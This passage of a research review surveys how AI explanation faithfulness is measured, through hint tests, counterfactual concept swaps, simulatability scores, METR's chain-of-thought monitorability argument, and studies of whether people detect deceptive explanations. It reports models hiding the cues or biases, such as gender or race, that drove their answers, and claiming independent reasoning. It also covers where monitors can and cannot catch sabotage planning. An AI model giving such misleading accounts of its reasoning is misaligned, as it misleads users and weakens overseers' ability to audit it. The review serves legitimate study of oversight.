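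Anthropic found that disclosure was lower on average for harder questions, so two tests with identical cues can give different rates if one uses more graduate-level science. A test can also measure disclosure only on questions where the cue changed the model's answer, and these differ between models. In Young's data, cues changed the answer in 20.2% of runs for MiniMax-M2.5 and 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

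Even on identical explanations, the rate depends on who or what judges them. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, ran three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested". The second ran the same search and sent any explanation without a match to a panel of three language models, which decided by majority. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the cue had served as a reason for the answer and had not just come up in passing. The overall rates were 74.4%, 82.6% and 69.7%. (The first figure is uncertain, because the word-search rates that Young gives for the separate cues imply an overall rate of about 82%.)

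The disagreement between the second and third classifiers depended heavily on the cue:

| Cue | Cases | Word search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata containing the answer | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| What the grading system expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Answer key from unauthorized access | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |

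For the professor's opinion, the word search and panel accepted 883 explanations that Sonnet rejected, and rejected only 2 that Sonnet accepted. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, on a scale where 0 means two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they always agree. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 under the word search and panel, with 98.9%, and seventh under Sonnet, with 68.3%.

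A model can mention a cue without admitting that it relied on it. For example, it might write, "The professor says B. Working through it myself, I also get B." A word search would count this as disclosure. But the selection step has already shown that the model chose a different answer without the professor's opinion, so unless that change happened by chance, the claim of independent agreement is false. This form of distortion is wrong weighting, because the explanation names the cause but denies that it mattered. Whether the model admits relying on the cue is therefore a better measure of distortion than whether it mentions the cue.

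A stricter standard doesn't guarantee accurate judgements. Young had no human labels and could only compare his classifiers with one another, so his comparison doesn't show which made fewer mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with human readings in 80% of cases, but a judge can reach a similar figure while missing most mentions of the cue if few explanations mention it.

For these reasons, the figures of 25%, 39% and 69.7% are not evidence that models became more open between 2025 and 2026. They support the weaker conclusion that explanations omit influential cues often enough to make silence about a factor poor evidence that it had no effect.

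There appear to be no published hint tests of the flagship models released in September 2026. Anyone running one from outside the companies would usually have only a summary of the chain of thought to judge.

### METR's reply

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, accepts that readers can't take everything in a chain of thought at face value, but argues that it may still be informative. METR asks whether the text contains enough information for developers to monitor a model in practice, which is a lower standard than including everything relevant to the decision. It suggests thinking of the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps the model plan and hold intermediate results, not as the model's story about its own reasoning.

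If that is right, the cues in the usual hint test are too easy. A model can copy "the answer is C" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write anything down. METR instead studied questions that a model couldn't feasibly answer without a clue, and had an automated monitor look for signs that the model was using one. METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* found that when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough evidence for the monitor to detect that use. Monitors were also more reliable at detecting complex reasoning than simple reasoning.

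This fits a limitation that Anthropic had acknowledged in its own test. The questions were not hard enough to require a chain of thought, and Anthropic thought a model might have to reveal its true reasoning on harder tasks.

METR's result is reassuring about dangers that take a lot of planning. If a model has to work out several steps of a sabotage attempt in writing, those steps are there for a monitor to find. The result is much less reassuring about the loan cases. Favouring one religion or postcode takes no intermediate steps, so a model can do it without writing about it, just as it can copy a letter. The result also applies only where a model depends on what it writes, which varies by model and task. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) deleted single steps from a Claude Opus model's reasoning on 486 medical questions, and its answers changed less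 than 2% of the time.

### Changing what the question already contains

A hint test can reveal only the effect of cues that researchers plant. *Walk the Talk?*, by Katie Matton and colleagues, instead tests whether details already in a question influence the model's answer.

In their opening example, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job. Candidate A was a 54-year-old man who was intelligent and compassionate. Candidate B was a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. Over 100 trials, the model preferred B 74% of the time. Its explanations referred to traits or skills in 85% of cases and to age in 62%, but never to gender. The researchers then swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else. The model then preferred A, now a 54-year-old woman, 70% of the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender. In one explanation from the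 first version, the model cited B's problem-solving skills as the deciding factor, while in one from the second, it cited A's age and experience as an advantage.

Matton and colleagues generalise this into a score for each question. They treat the question as containing a set of *concepts*, such as the candidates' ages or genders, each of which has a current value and some plausible alternatives. The causal effect of a concept $C$ in question $x$ is the average change in the model's answers when $C$ takes one of its alternative values:

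$$\mathrm{CE}(x, C) = \frac{1}{|V'|} \sum_{c' \in V'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\big)$$

Here $V'$ is the set of alternative values, $x_{c \to c'}$ is the question with the value $c$ changed to $c'$, and $P(Y \mid x)$ gives the probability of each answer to $x$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and is 0 when they are identical.

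The effect implied by the explanations, $\mathrm{EE}(x, C)$, is the share of them that present $C$ as an influence, averaged over all values of $C$, including the original. The faithfulness score for the question is the correlation between CE and EE across its concepts, so explanations score well if they often cite the concepts with large effects and seldom cite the others.

In the nursing example, if swapping the genders is the only alternative considered, the effect of gender is

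$$0.70 \ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30 \ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

while the effect that the explanations imply is 0.

To apply this to whole sets of questions, Matton and colleagues had a second language model list the concepts in each question, propose alternative values and rewrite the question. They sampled several answers to every version. Because so few samples give a noisy estimate of the probabilities, they used a statistical model that pools information across questions, which assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size. If gender affects a model's answer about one job application, it probably affects its answers about others, though perhaps in a different direction.

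The tests covered GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions designed to bring out social bias, the models' explanations hid the influence of bias, as Turpin and colleagues had already found, and also hid the influence of the models' safety measures. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three models, gave the most faithful explanations on these questions. On medical questions, the explanations were misleading about which pieces of evidence had affected the answer.

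This kind of result is more useful to an auditor than a disclosure rate. An employer who learns that the explanations hide the effect of gender knows not to use the model to compare men with women, whereas a disclosure rate of 40% is only a reason to be wary. However, the correlation depends only on the relative sizes of the effects and mention rates. If three concepts have effects of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the explanations mention them 1%, 2% and 3% of the time, the score is a perfect 1, although almost every explanation leaves out all three. The method also relies on the second model to change one concept and nothing else, which is hard when concepts are linked, as age and years of experience are.

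*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies a similar comparison to pictures. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, and asked eight open models the same question about the original and edited pictures. They checked whether the explanations were more likely to mention the object when removing it had shifted the answer probabilities a lot. The explanations often omitted objects with a large effect and mentioned ones with a small effect. Since an editor can leave traces that affect the answer, the researchers also ran pictures through it without removing anything. This shifted the answers less than removing an object did.

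Explanations written after the answer tracked the effect of the missing object better than chains of thought written before it, so reasoning written first is not always the more accurate account. The models wrote short explanations on request, with any built-in thinking mode switched off where possible, so the result may not apply to reasoning models.

The same experiment shows how a scoring rule can hide a problem. A simpler rule counts a failure only when removing the object changes the model's chosen answer and neither explanation mentions the object. If removal changes the answer in 5% of pairs, a model whose explanations never mention the object still scores 95%. Many scores under this rule were close to the maximum and therefore uninformative. Hint tests avoid this problem by dividing only by the number of cases in which the answer changed.

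### Removing the words a model calls important

The tests so far start from something that affects the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it, so they mainly catch omissions. Madsen and colleagues (2024) instead start from the explanation. They ask the model which words mattered, remove those words and check whether the answer stays the same.

Suppose a model classifies the film review "The plot drags, but the acting is wonderful" as positive and names "wonderful" as the important word. A tester deletes the word and asks for a classification in a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier answer. If the model still calls the review positive, "wonderful" was not necessary for the answer, and the explanation may be false.

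Deleting a word that influenced a model's answer may not change the answer, because an answer can have more than one sufficient cause. If a review contains "superb" and another positive word, either might be enough for a positive classification, so deleting one wouldn't show whether it influenced the original answer. Asking the model for every important word helps, but a model could then always pass by naming the whole review, since deleting it would leave nothing to classify. A fair test therefore has to compare the effect of deleting the named words with the effect of deleting an equal number of other words.

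Deleting a word also damages the text, and the model may handle damaged text differently from an ordinary review. A changed answer could then reflect the damage more than the loss of the word. Matton and colleagues reduce this risk by having a language model write a natural replacement, though the replacement can introduce new information.

### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank object that tests of this kind measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. The tests check whether a model's explanation and its answers to two versions of a question fit together. Faithfulness concerns the process inside the model, which none of the tests examine.

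The objection is correct that a good score doesn't prove an explanation true. If the program that carries digits and the one that looks up sums both claimed to carry digits, they would get the same score on any such test, although only one claim would be true. For the same reason, changing the input can't reveal that Claude 3.5 Haiku describes the school method of addition when it used a different one, or that a program wrote its page of deliberation after deciding.

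A bad score on an input test can expose false claims about which parts of the input mattered, but a good score can't certify that an explanation describes the process correctly. If changing only the postcode changes a lender's decision, then the postcode affects the decision. A letter that leads the applicant to believe otherwise is false, whatever is happening inside the lender's program, and its inconsistency with the program's behaviour is enough to show distortion. The same logic applies to language models, though the inference takes more samples.

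Changing the input gives only indirect evidence about the explanation of a single answer, because the model may use a different process for the new input. The nursing experiment shows that gender affected GPT-3.5's preferences over 100 trials, but not which of the 74 decisions in favour of the woman would have gone the other way.

Parcalabescu and Frank also developed a measure called CC-SHAP. As Zaman and Srivastava describe it, CC-SHAP estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the answer, does the same for the reasoning text, and compares the two. It can detect influences too weak to change the answer. But the objection still applies, because a match shows only that the answer and the explanation depended on the same parts of the input. In the nurse example, gender could strongly affect both the model's choice and the excuse it gave, as when it praised problem-solving in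 one version and experience in the other. The two sets of contributions might then match well, even though the explanation never mentions gender.

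## Testing explanations by predicting further answers

A hint test checks whether an explanation mentions one particular cause. Researchers can also show the explanation to an observer and measure whether it helps the observer predict the model's answers to other questions. *Simulatability* is how well an observer can predict these answers after reading the explanation. The rationale is that a faithful explanation reveals the criteria behind a decision, so someone who has read it should predict similar decisions better than someone who saw only the answer.

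The observer has to predict what the model will answer, even if that answer is wrong. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model that explains, "I refuse prompts if and only if they contain the word 'bomb'." This is a poor policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a user can predict exactly when the model will refuse. Observers can mistakenly answer the question themselves. The instructions to the observing model in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) include a reminder that the other model is sometimes wrong.

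### One patient at two ages

Mayne and colleagues illustrate the idea with two patients whose records differ only in age. The version below takes its medical details from one of their questions, but the answers and explanations are invented.

A model reads the medical record of a man in his forties. His chest pain is not typical of angina, one part of his heart tracing (the ST segment) is flat, and his other results are normal. The model answers that he does not have heart disease and explains why. An observer sees the record and the answer, but not the explanation, and has to predict the model's answer for a man over 60 with the same results. The observer guesses "no disease", then reads the explanation and guesses again. The model then answers "heart disease" for the older man.

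If the explanation was "His pain is not typical and most of his tests are normal", the observer has no reason to change the prediction and is wrong both with and without the explanation. If it was "A flat ST segment is not worrying at his age, though it would be in an older man", the observer changes the prediction and is right. The improvement shows that the explanation conveyed the effect of age, and nobody had to judge how convincing it was. A single pair could give this result by chance, so researchers average over thousands of pairs.

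### Precision and plausibility

Researchers had long used simulatability to evaluate other kinds of explanation. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) applied this test to free-form prose explanations, by their own account for the first time, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2024. In their main example, GPT-4 answers that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, because the sandwich contains bacon and people in Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it answers that it isn't. Although the explanation is reasonable as a statement about Morocco, it misleads readers about how GPT-4 will answer a related question.

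They score an explanation on two measures. Let $C^*$ be a set of related questions to which the explanation implies an answer, $h(x')$ the answer that the observer infers for question $x'$, and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. *Precision* is the share of these questions on which the two agree:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|}\sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbf{1}[h(x') = o_{x'}]$$

*Generality* is one minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in $C^*$. "Humans do not eat meat" applies to more varied questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it is more general.

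With people as observers, precision on yes/no questions of fact was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and between 81% and 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. Whether the model wrote its explanation before or after the answer made no clear difference. On a second task, choosing which of two replies people would prefer, GPT-4 served as the observer and precision was higher, at 85% to 93%.

Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. The ratings barely correlated with precision (0.012, or 0.021 when computed from ranks). The raters agreed with one another much more closely, at about 0.38, so disagreement about plausibility can't account for the weak correlation. Sampling error in precision might account for some of it, since each explanation had at most ten related questions and observers could infer an answer to only about six in ten of them. Still,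 the result doesn't support the hope that models trained to please human raters will learn to explain themselves more precisely.

Low precision does not always mean that an explanation is unfaithful. Suppose a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and its explanation compares their weights. An observer then has to predict the model's answer to whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Mayne and colleagues point out that this answer depends on the model's estimate of a dollar bill's weight. The observer could understand the model's reasoning perfectly and still predict the wrong answer.

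Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, extended the test to longer outputs, where nobody could predict the exact wording. People checked whether GPT-4 Turbo's new output contained the items that an explanation had led them to expect. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for news summaries but only 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions. The medical figures are less reliable because the program used to split explanations into items was correct only 57% of the time.

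### How much the explanation adds

Precision has no baseline. An observer who never saw the explanation might also be right 80% of the time, perhaps by assuming that the model will repeat its first answer. Mayne and colleagues therefore compare the observers' accuracy without the explanation, $A_0$, with their accuracy after reading it, $A_1$. The *normalized simulatability gain* is

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

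The denominator is the largest possible improvement. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made prediction perfect, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative value means they made prediction worse. For GPT-5.2, prediction accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, a gain of 9.55 points out of a possible 27.5, or about 35%.

The questions came from seven datasets. Six covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, personal income and bank marketing results. The seventh, Moral Machines, consists of dilemmas in which a self-driving car must kill one group of people or another. For the first six, each related question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Using real records avoids the impossible patients that artificial changes can create, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause after 40. Mayne and colleagues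 took 1,000 pairs from each dataset, 7,000 in all, and used five language models as observers, with no human participants.

Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The last column of this selection gives the share of explanations after which all five observers were wrong.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | All five wrong |
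|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The averages combine subjects with very different results. NSG was 42.8% on the diabetes questions and 6.0% on Moral Machines, where the explanations from every Gemma 3 model made prediction worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on Moral Machines.

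Explanations helped partly by making observers less likely to wrongly expect a small change in the question to change the answer. In cases where the model's answer stayed the same, observers wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without explanations, depending on the observer, and 12% to 20% of the time with them. The two observers that predicted best without explanations gained least from them, about 5 points compared with 11 or 12 for the others.

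### Explanations from other models

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's further answers, whether or not it accurately describes the model. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a saleswoman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 put most weight on her short time at the company, while Claude stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and education. In the related question, she had a postgraduate degree and had been at the company for three to five years. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when given that model's own explanation, and incorrectly when Mayne and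 colleagues swapped the explanations.

In all five model families, self-explanations helped observers more than explanations from other models did, even when the other models were stronger. The difference was only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with self-explanations and 31.7% with explanations from other models. Explanations from other models kept 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of what helped the observers was information that another model could supply. That information may still be true of the model being explained, since models trained on similar text may well weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways.

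Mayne and colleagues attribute the advantage to privileged self-knowledge. Some of the advantage could come from models reading their own reasoning traces, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write such traces, had a small advantage too. The result shows that self-explanations carry information specific to the model, but not that the model observed its own processing. GPT-5.2 may have a stable tendency to treat short tenure as a risk, which would shape both its predictions and what it writes about employees. Distinguishing these possibilities requires evidence from inside the model.

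### When every observer is wrong

For 5% to 15% of the explanations, all five observers made the wrong prediction. Mayne and colleagues call these explanations "egregiously misleading" in the conference abstract and "highly misleading" in the full paper.

One of these cases is a dilemma from Moral Machines in which a car can continue ahead and kill the four men inside it, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, saying that a car should not actively steer into people. When the researchers swapped the genders, both models chose to swerve. In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married manager earned over $50,000 and gave her occupation as the main reason. It reversed the prediction when she was black and divorced instead, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because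 both changed at once, we can't tell from this pair which of them mattered.

The rate is a rough guide to how often explanations mislead. The definition doesn't require the observers to have been right before they read the explanation, so it includes questions they would have got wrong anyway. It also leaves out explanations that misled only four of them. Chance affects the rate too, because each model answered each question only once. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an ideal observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would reach an NSG of 77.8%, compared with the actual 35.6%. Randomness in the model's answers would then account for about a third of the shortfall from 100%.

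They also looked at which features, when changed, made these failures more common. On the income questions, changing education or occupation raised the rate, but changing race, sex or age did not. They conclude that the failures occur mostly because relevant reasoning is hard to put into words, not because of an attempt to hide social bias.

### People and models as observers

People may benefit much less from self-explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on yes/no questions, before and after reading its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some volunteers changed a correct prediction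 because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

Across explanations from three models, the gains averaged about 30 percentage points for a weaker model observer and 15 for a stronger one. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the model observers could apparently decline to guess, and an explanation may have made them more likely to guess. But on the questions people also answered, the model observer made the same prediction as the human only about 60% of the time. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another, so models seem to be reasonable substitutes for human observers in some set-ups and poor ones in others. The large gains that Mayne and colleagues report are therefore evidence about automated checkers and may not apply to human readers.

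A later paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), compared self-explanations with *verbalized feature attributions*. Software produces these by altering parts of the input, measuring how much the output changes, and reporting the most influential part in words. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. The observer, again a model (GPT-5 mini), predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The table shows the range of gains in exactly correct predictions across the three models, in percentage points.

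| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, quoted in a fixed template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Feature attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, quoted in a fixed template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Much of the benefit from chains of thought was not specific to the model that wrote them. A chain from Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2 points. The chain probably helped the observer understand the passage, which is useful for predicting any competent reader's answers. Mayne and colleagues found the opposite ranking when they compared the Qwen 3 models' reasoning traces with the explanations in their final responses. The final explanations had the higher NSG and were much shorter,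 averaging 135 words compared with 722 for the traces.

The positive results may also depend on the kind of task. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested open-ended explanations from two Qwen models on five observing models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and found no benefit. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak observers but hurt strong ones, because they contained confident, specific predictions that were often wrong. The paper suggests its tasks differed from those of Mayne and colleagues.

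### From prediction to faithfulness

Like the other tests that change the input, a prediction test can miss a false account of the process. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim that it carries digits lets an observer correctly predict its answer to 47 + 38, but an observer who can add would make the same prediction without the claim. If the model adds reliably, NSG is undefined because it comes to zero divided by zero.

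A false explanation can also pass a test made up of realistic questions. If most people in the postcodes on the loan program's list have recently changed jobs, the false letter about employment will predict many of the decisions on applications drawn from the lender's records. To tell a real cause from a feature that usually accompanies it, testers sometimes need the artificial changes that Mayne and colleagues avoid.

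A faithful explanation can also fail to help an observer predict a model's further answers. Chen and colleagues note that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it but useless to a human observer. The feature attributions are a milder case, since the single words they identified had a measured influence on the answer but didn't help the observer.

An average gain also doesn't show how many correct predictions the explanations made wrong. GPT-5.2's gain of 9.55 points is the share of predictions that its explanations corrected minus the share that they made wrong. They could have corrected about 10% and made almost none wrong, or corrected about 20% and made about 10% wrong. The difference matters a lot to a user who relies on a single explanation. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

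### Why hint tests look worse

Models often leave out a cue that changed their answer in hint tests. Two differences between these tests and NSG may explain why the results here are more positive. NSG measures whether anything in an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers, while a hint test measures only whether the explanation discloses one cause. Hint tests also include only cases in which the cue changed the answer, whereas NSG includes the many related questions on which the answer stays the same.

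The same explanations can do well on one test and fail the other. Imagine a lender whose model considers income, debts and postcode, and whose letters describe the first two accurately and never mention the third. A tester tries 1,000 related applications, of which only 50 differ in postcode:

| Applications | Correct without the letter | Correct with the letter |
|---|---|---|
| 950 that differ in income or debts | 680 | 800 |
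| 50 that differ only in postcode | 20 | 10 |
| All 1,000 | 700 | 810 |

NSG is 110 out of a possible 300, or about 37%, slightly above the highest overall figure for any of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested. But a test of whether the letters disclose the postcode's effect would give a rate of zero, and the letters made predictions less accurate on those 50 applications.

Mayne and colleagues argue that hint tests will become less informative as models learn to resist planted cues, although cues still worked on the open models that Young tested in 2026. Their own measure doesn't need a cue, but it can reveal a hidden influence only if the related questions vary that influence often enough. An auditor worried about a particular influence should therefore choose questions that vary it. Mayne and colleagues tried something similar, using questions designed to reveal social stereotypes,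 such as whether a professor or a truck driver is incompetent. On these questions, NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both on the main set.

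## What readers can detect from the text alone

Most people who use language models read an explanation once, and can check only whether it is consistent with itself and with what they already know. They are like a loan applicant, who usually has only the lender's letter explaining its decision, while an auditor can send the lender hundreds of test applications.

### Signs of distortion

Some explanations contradict themselves. In the triangle solution that gives 16 cm for the third side and later adds 13, a careful reader can tell that the written step didn't produce the answer. Others conflict with facts the reader knows, such as when they get a sum wrong or cite information the model never received. A reader may also notice that a conclusion appears without the steps needed to reach it.

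In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used signs like these to sort more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models. Two experts marked each chain as faithful or unfaithful and gave a reason. Skipped steps were the most common sign of unfaithfulness (24%), followed by selective explanation (20%). The experts discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't settle. Their final agreement was high, with Cohen's kappa between 0.81 and 0.97 depending on the subject.

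That agreement shows that two people can read the signs the same way, but it doesn't show that the signs reflect what the model did. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the visible signs are a substitute for the model's internal reasoning, which nobody can observe. If a chain omitted its real cause without leaving a sign, the experts would have had no reason to mark it unfaithful.

Faithful explanations can show the same signs, so even an attentive reader will raise some false alarms. A model may skip a step because it is obvious. The perimeter of 32 cm was wrong, but the explanation correctly showed that the model had copied it from the question.

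A fluent explanation that leaves out the real reason shows no sign of the omission. Suppose one lender refuses everyone in a listed postcode, and another refuses everyone with less than a year in their job. An applicant from a listed postcode, eight months into a new job, applies to both and gets the same letter from each: "We refused your application because of your short employment." Only the second lender's letter is true. But the first lender's letter doesn't contradict itself, the applicant's employment really is short, and the refusal follows sensibly from the reason. Anyone judging by the text alone must give both letters the same verdict, so for letters like these the hit rate equals the false-alarm rate, however skilled the reader is.

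*Deceptive AI Explanations* (Schneider, Meske and Vlachos, 2022) proves a similar result for programs that sort inputs into classes. If a program always calls cats dogs and always gives reasons that would fit a dog, someone who doesn't know what cats and dogs are can't detect this. The paper also proves that someone can detect an omitted feature by comparing two inputs that differ only in that feature and get different decisions. A single letter can't provide that comparison, but two otherwise identical applications with different postcodes and different decisions would.

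### What a weak signal is worth

Only some distorted explanations will contain signs of the distortion, so a reader may do slightly better than guessing. Suppose the loan program sends 1,000 explanations, 200 of them distorted, and a reader flags 30% of the distorted ones and 25% of the faithful ones.

| | Distorted | Faithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 200 | 260 |
| Not flagged | 140 | 600 | 740 |
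| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Only 60 of the reader's 260 flags (23%) are right, and picking letters at random would be right 20% of the time. The reader's acceptance of a letter is no more informative, since 140 of the 740 accepted letters (19%) are distorted.

Psychologists summarise this kind of performance with the *sensitivity index*, $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime"). The idea is that every explanation strikes the reader as more or less suspicious, and the reader flags those above some threshold. If suspicion follows a bell curve for faithful explanations and another of the same width for distorted ones, $d'$ is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations:

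$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, $F$ is the false-alarm rate, and $z(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For this reader, $z(0.30)$ is −0.52 and $z(0.25)$ is −0.67, so $d'$ is about 0.15. A $d'$ of 0 means the reader can't tell the two kinds of letter apart. The checker from the start of the report, with a hit rate of 75% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, has a $d'$ of about 1.96.

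A reader given two letters, one distorted and one faithful, would pick out the distorted letter about 54% of the time with a $d'$ of 0.15 and about 92% of the time with a $d'$ of 1.96.

The index separates a reader's ability from their general level of suspicion. If the reader with a $d'$ of 0.15 flagged only 10% of the faithful letters, the hit rate would fall to about 13%, and 24% of the flags would be right. If the same reader flagged half the faithful letters, the hit rate would rise to about 56%, but only 22% of the flags would be right. Telling people to be more sceptical changes their threshold for flagging a letter, which barely helps when $d'$ is this low.

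### Do people notice false explanations?

Few experiments have tested this directly, and each has a weakness that limits what it shows about self-explanations.

Schneider and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of 140, after removing those who rushed or gave the same answer every time. Each participant saw 25 film reviews that a neural network had classified as positive or negative, with the supposedly influential words highlighted. For some reviews, the researchers reversed the network's classification and highlighted words that supported the reversed version. Participants rated how far they agreed that each classification was correct, on a scale from 1 to 5. Average agreement was 3.74 for genuine classifications and 3.58 for reversed ones. The difference was statistically significant, but on average participants leaned towards agreeing with both.

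Schneider and colleagues conclude that deceptive explanations can fool people. However, they asked participants about the classification, not the highlights. A participant could reject a reversed classification by reading the review and ignoring the explanation, so the result mostly reflects how well people notice wrong answers.

Automated detectors did much better. Schneider and colleagues trained them on labelled examples, each containing the text, the highlights and the reported classification. The researchers reversed classifications and also altered the explanations, by dropping certain words from the highlights or randomly changing the importance scores. Given enough information about the subject, the detectors were more than 80% accurate, and more than 90% accurate on larger alterations. On the slightest alterations, their accuracy rarely passed 60%, when guessing would give 50%.

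The "knowledge" here was the set of labelled examples, which the recipient of a single letter doesn't have. Schneider and colleagues also tried detection without labels. They trained 35 approximate copies of the classifier and checked whether the reported explanations were unusual compared with the copies' explanations. This worked only for stronger alterations or when the researchers knew a lot about the original classifier's design. The finding that machines can detect deceptive explanations therefore applies to an auditor with a large archive, and only to explanations made of highlighted words, which are much simpler than prose.

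In *Assessing the trustworthiness and acceptability of explanations for machine learning*, a master's thesis at LUT University in Finland, Aziz (2026) asked eight participants to rate 100 hate speech classifications for faithfulness, plausibility and trustworthiness. The classifications came in four versions: a bare label from BERT, an older language model; an explanation by a GPT model; a GPT explanation of BERT's label; and a GPT explanation that also drew on software estimates of which words mattered. The correlation between participants' faithfulness ratings and the thesis's measure of actual faithfulness was below 0.03 in every case. Adding the word estimates raised the faithfulness ratings by about 0.17 points on a five-point scale, but participants got no better at recognising which explanations were faithful.

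The thesis measured actual faithfulness by comparing explanations with the words that people had marked in the dataset as reasons for each label. The measure therefore captures agreement with human reasons, not with the model's processing. If a model classified a post by its spelling, an explanation that cited an insult in the post would still score well. The thesis also had only eight participants, so it is weak evidence that people can't recognise faithful explanations. Aziz also found that trust in wrong classifications was 96% to 98% of trust in right ones. That result doesn't depend on the faithfulness measure, but it concerns wrong answers rather than unfaithful explanations.

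### Missing a clue in plain sight

*My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) studied deliberately false explanations. Eighty people guessed whether old Eurovision songs had come first or last, then saw predictions that an AI system had supposedly made from only the artist, country and lyrics. Half of them also saw explanations. The system didn't exist, and ChatGPT had written each explanation around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

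Some explanations praised the singer's delivery or the tempo, which the system had no information about. No participant remarked on this. Of the 23 who answered questions about the explanations, a few thought the system had used features of the music, and 10 called the explanations somewhat, fairly or very plausible. One person noticed that explanations that each seemed plausible contradicted one another.

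The participants didn't believe everything they read. Only 7 of the 40 people who saw explanations switched to the system's prediction, compared with 10 of the 40 who saw none. But they didn't give the impossible claims as a reason for their doubts. Spillner and colleagues hadn't asked anyone to look for false explanations, so a warning might have led to more detections. Their study also had no faithful explanations for comparison, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

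### Which sentence led to which?

The most careful test, *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025), examined how people interpret reasoning traces. The researchers had two open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, solve simple arithmetic problems. They then deleted one sentence at a time from each trace and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the meaning changed, the deleted sentence had influenced the later one.

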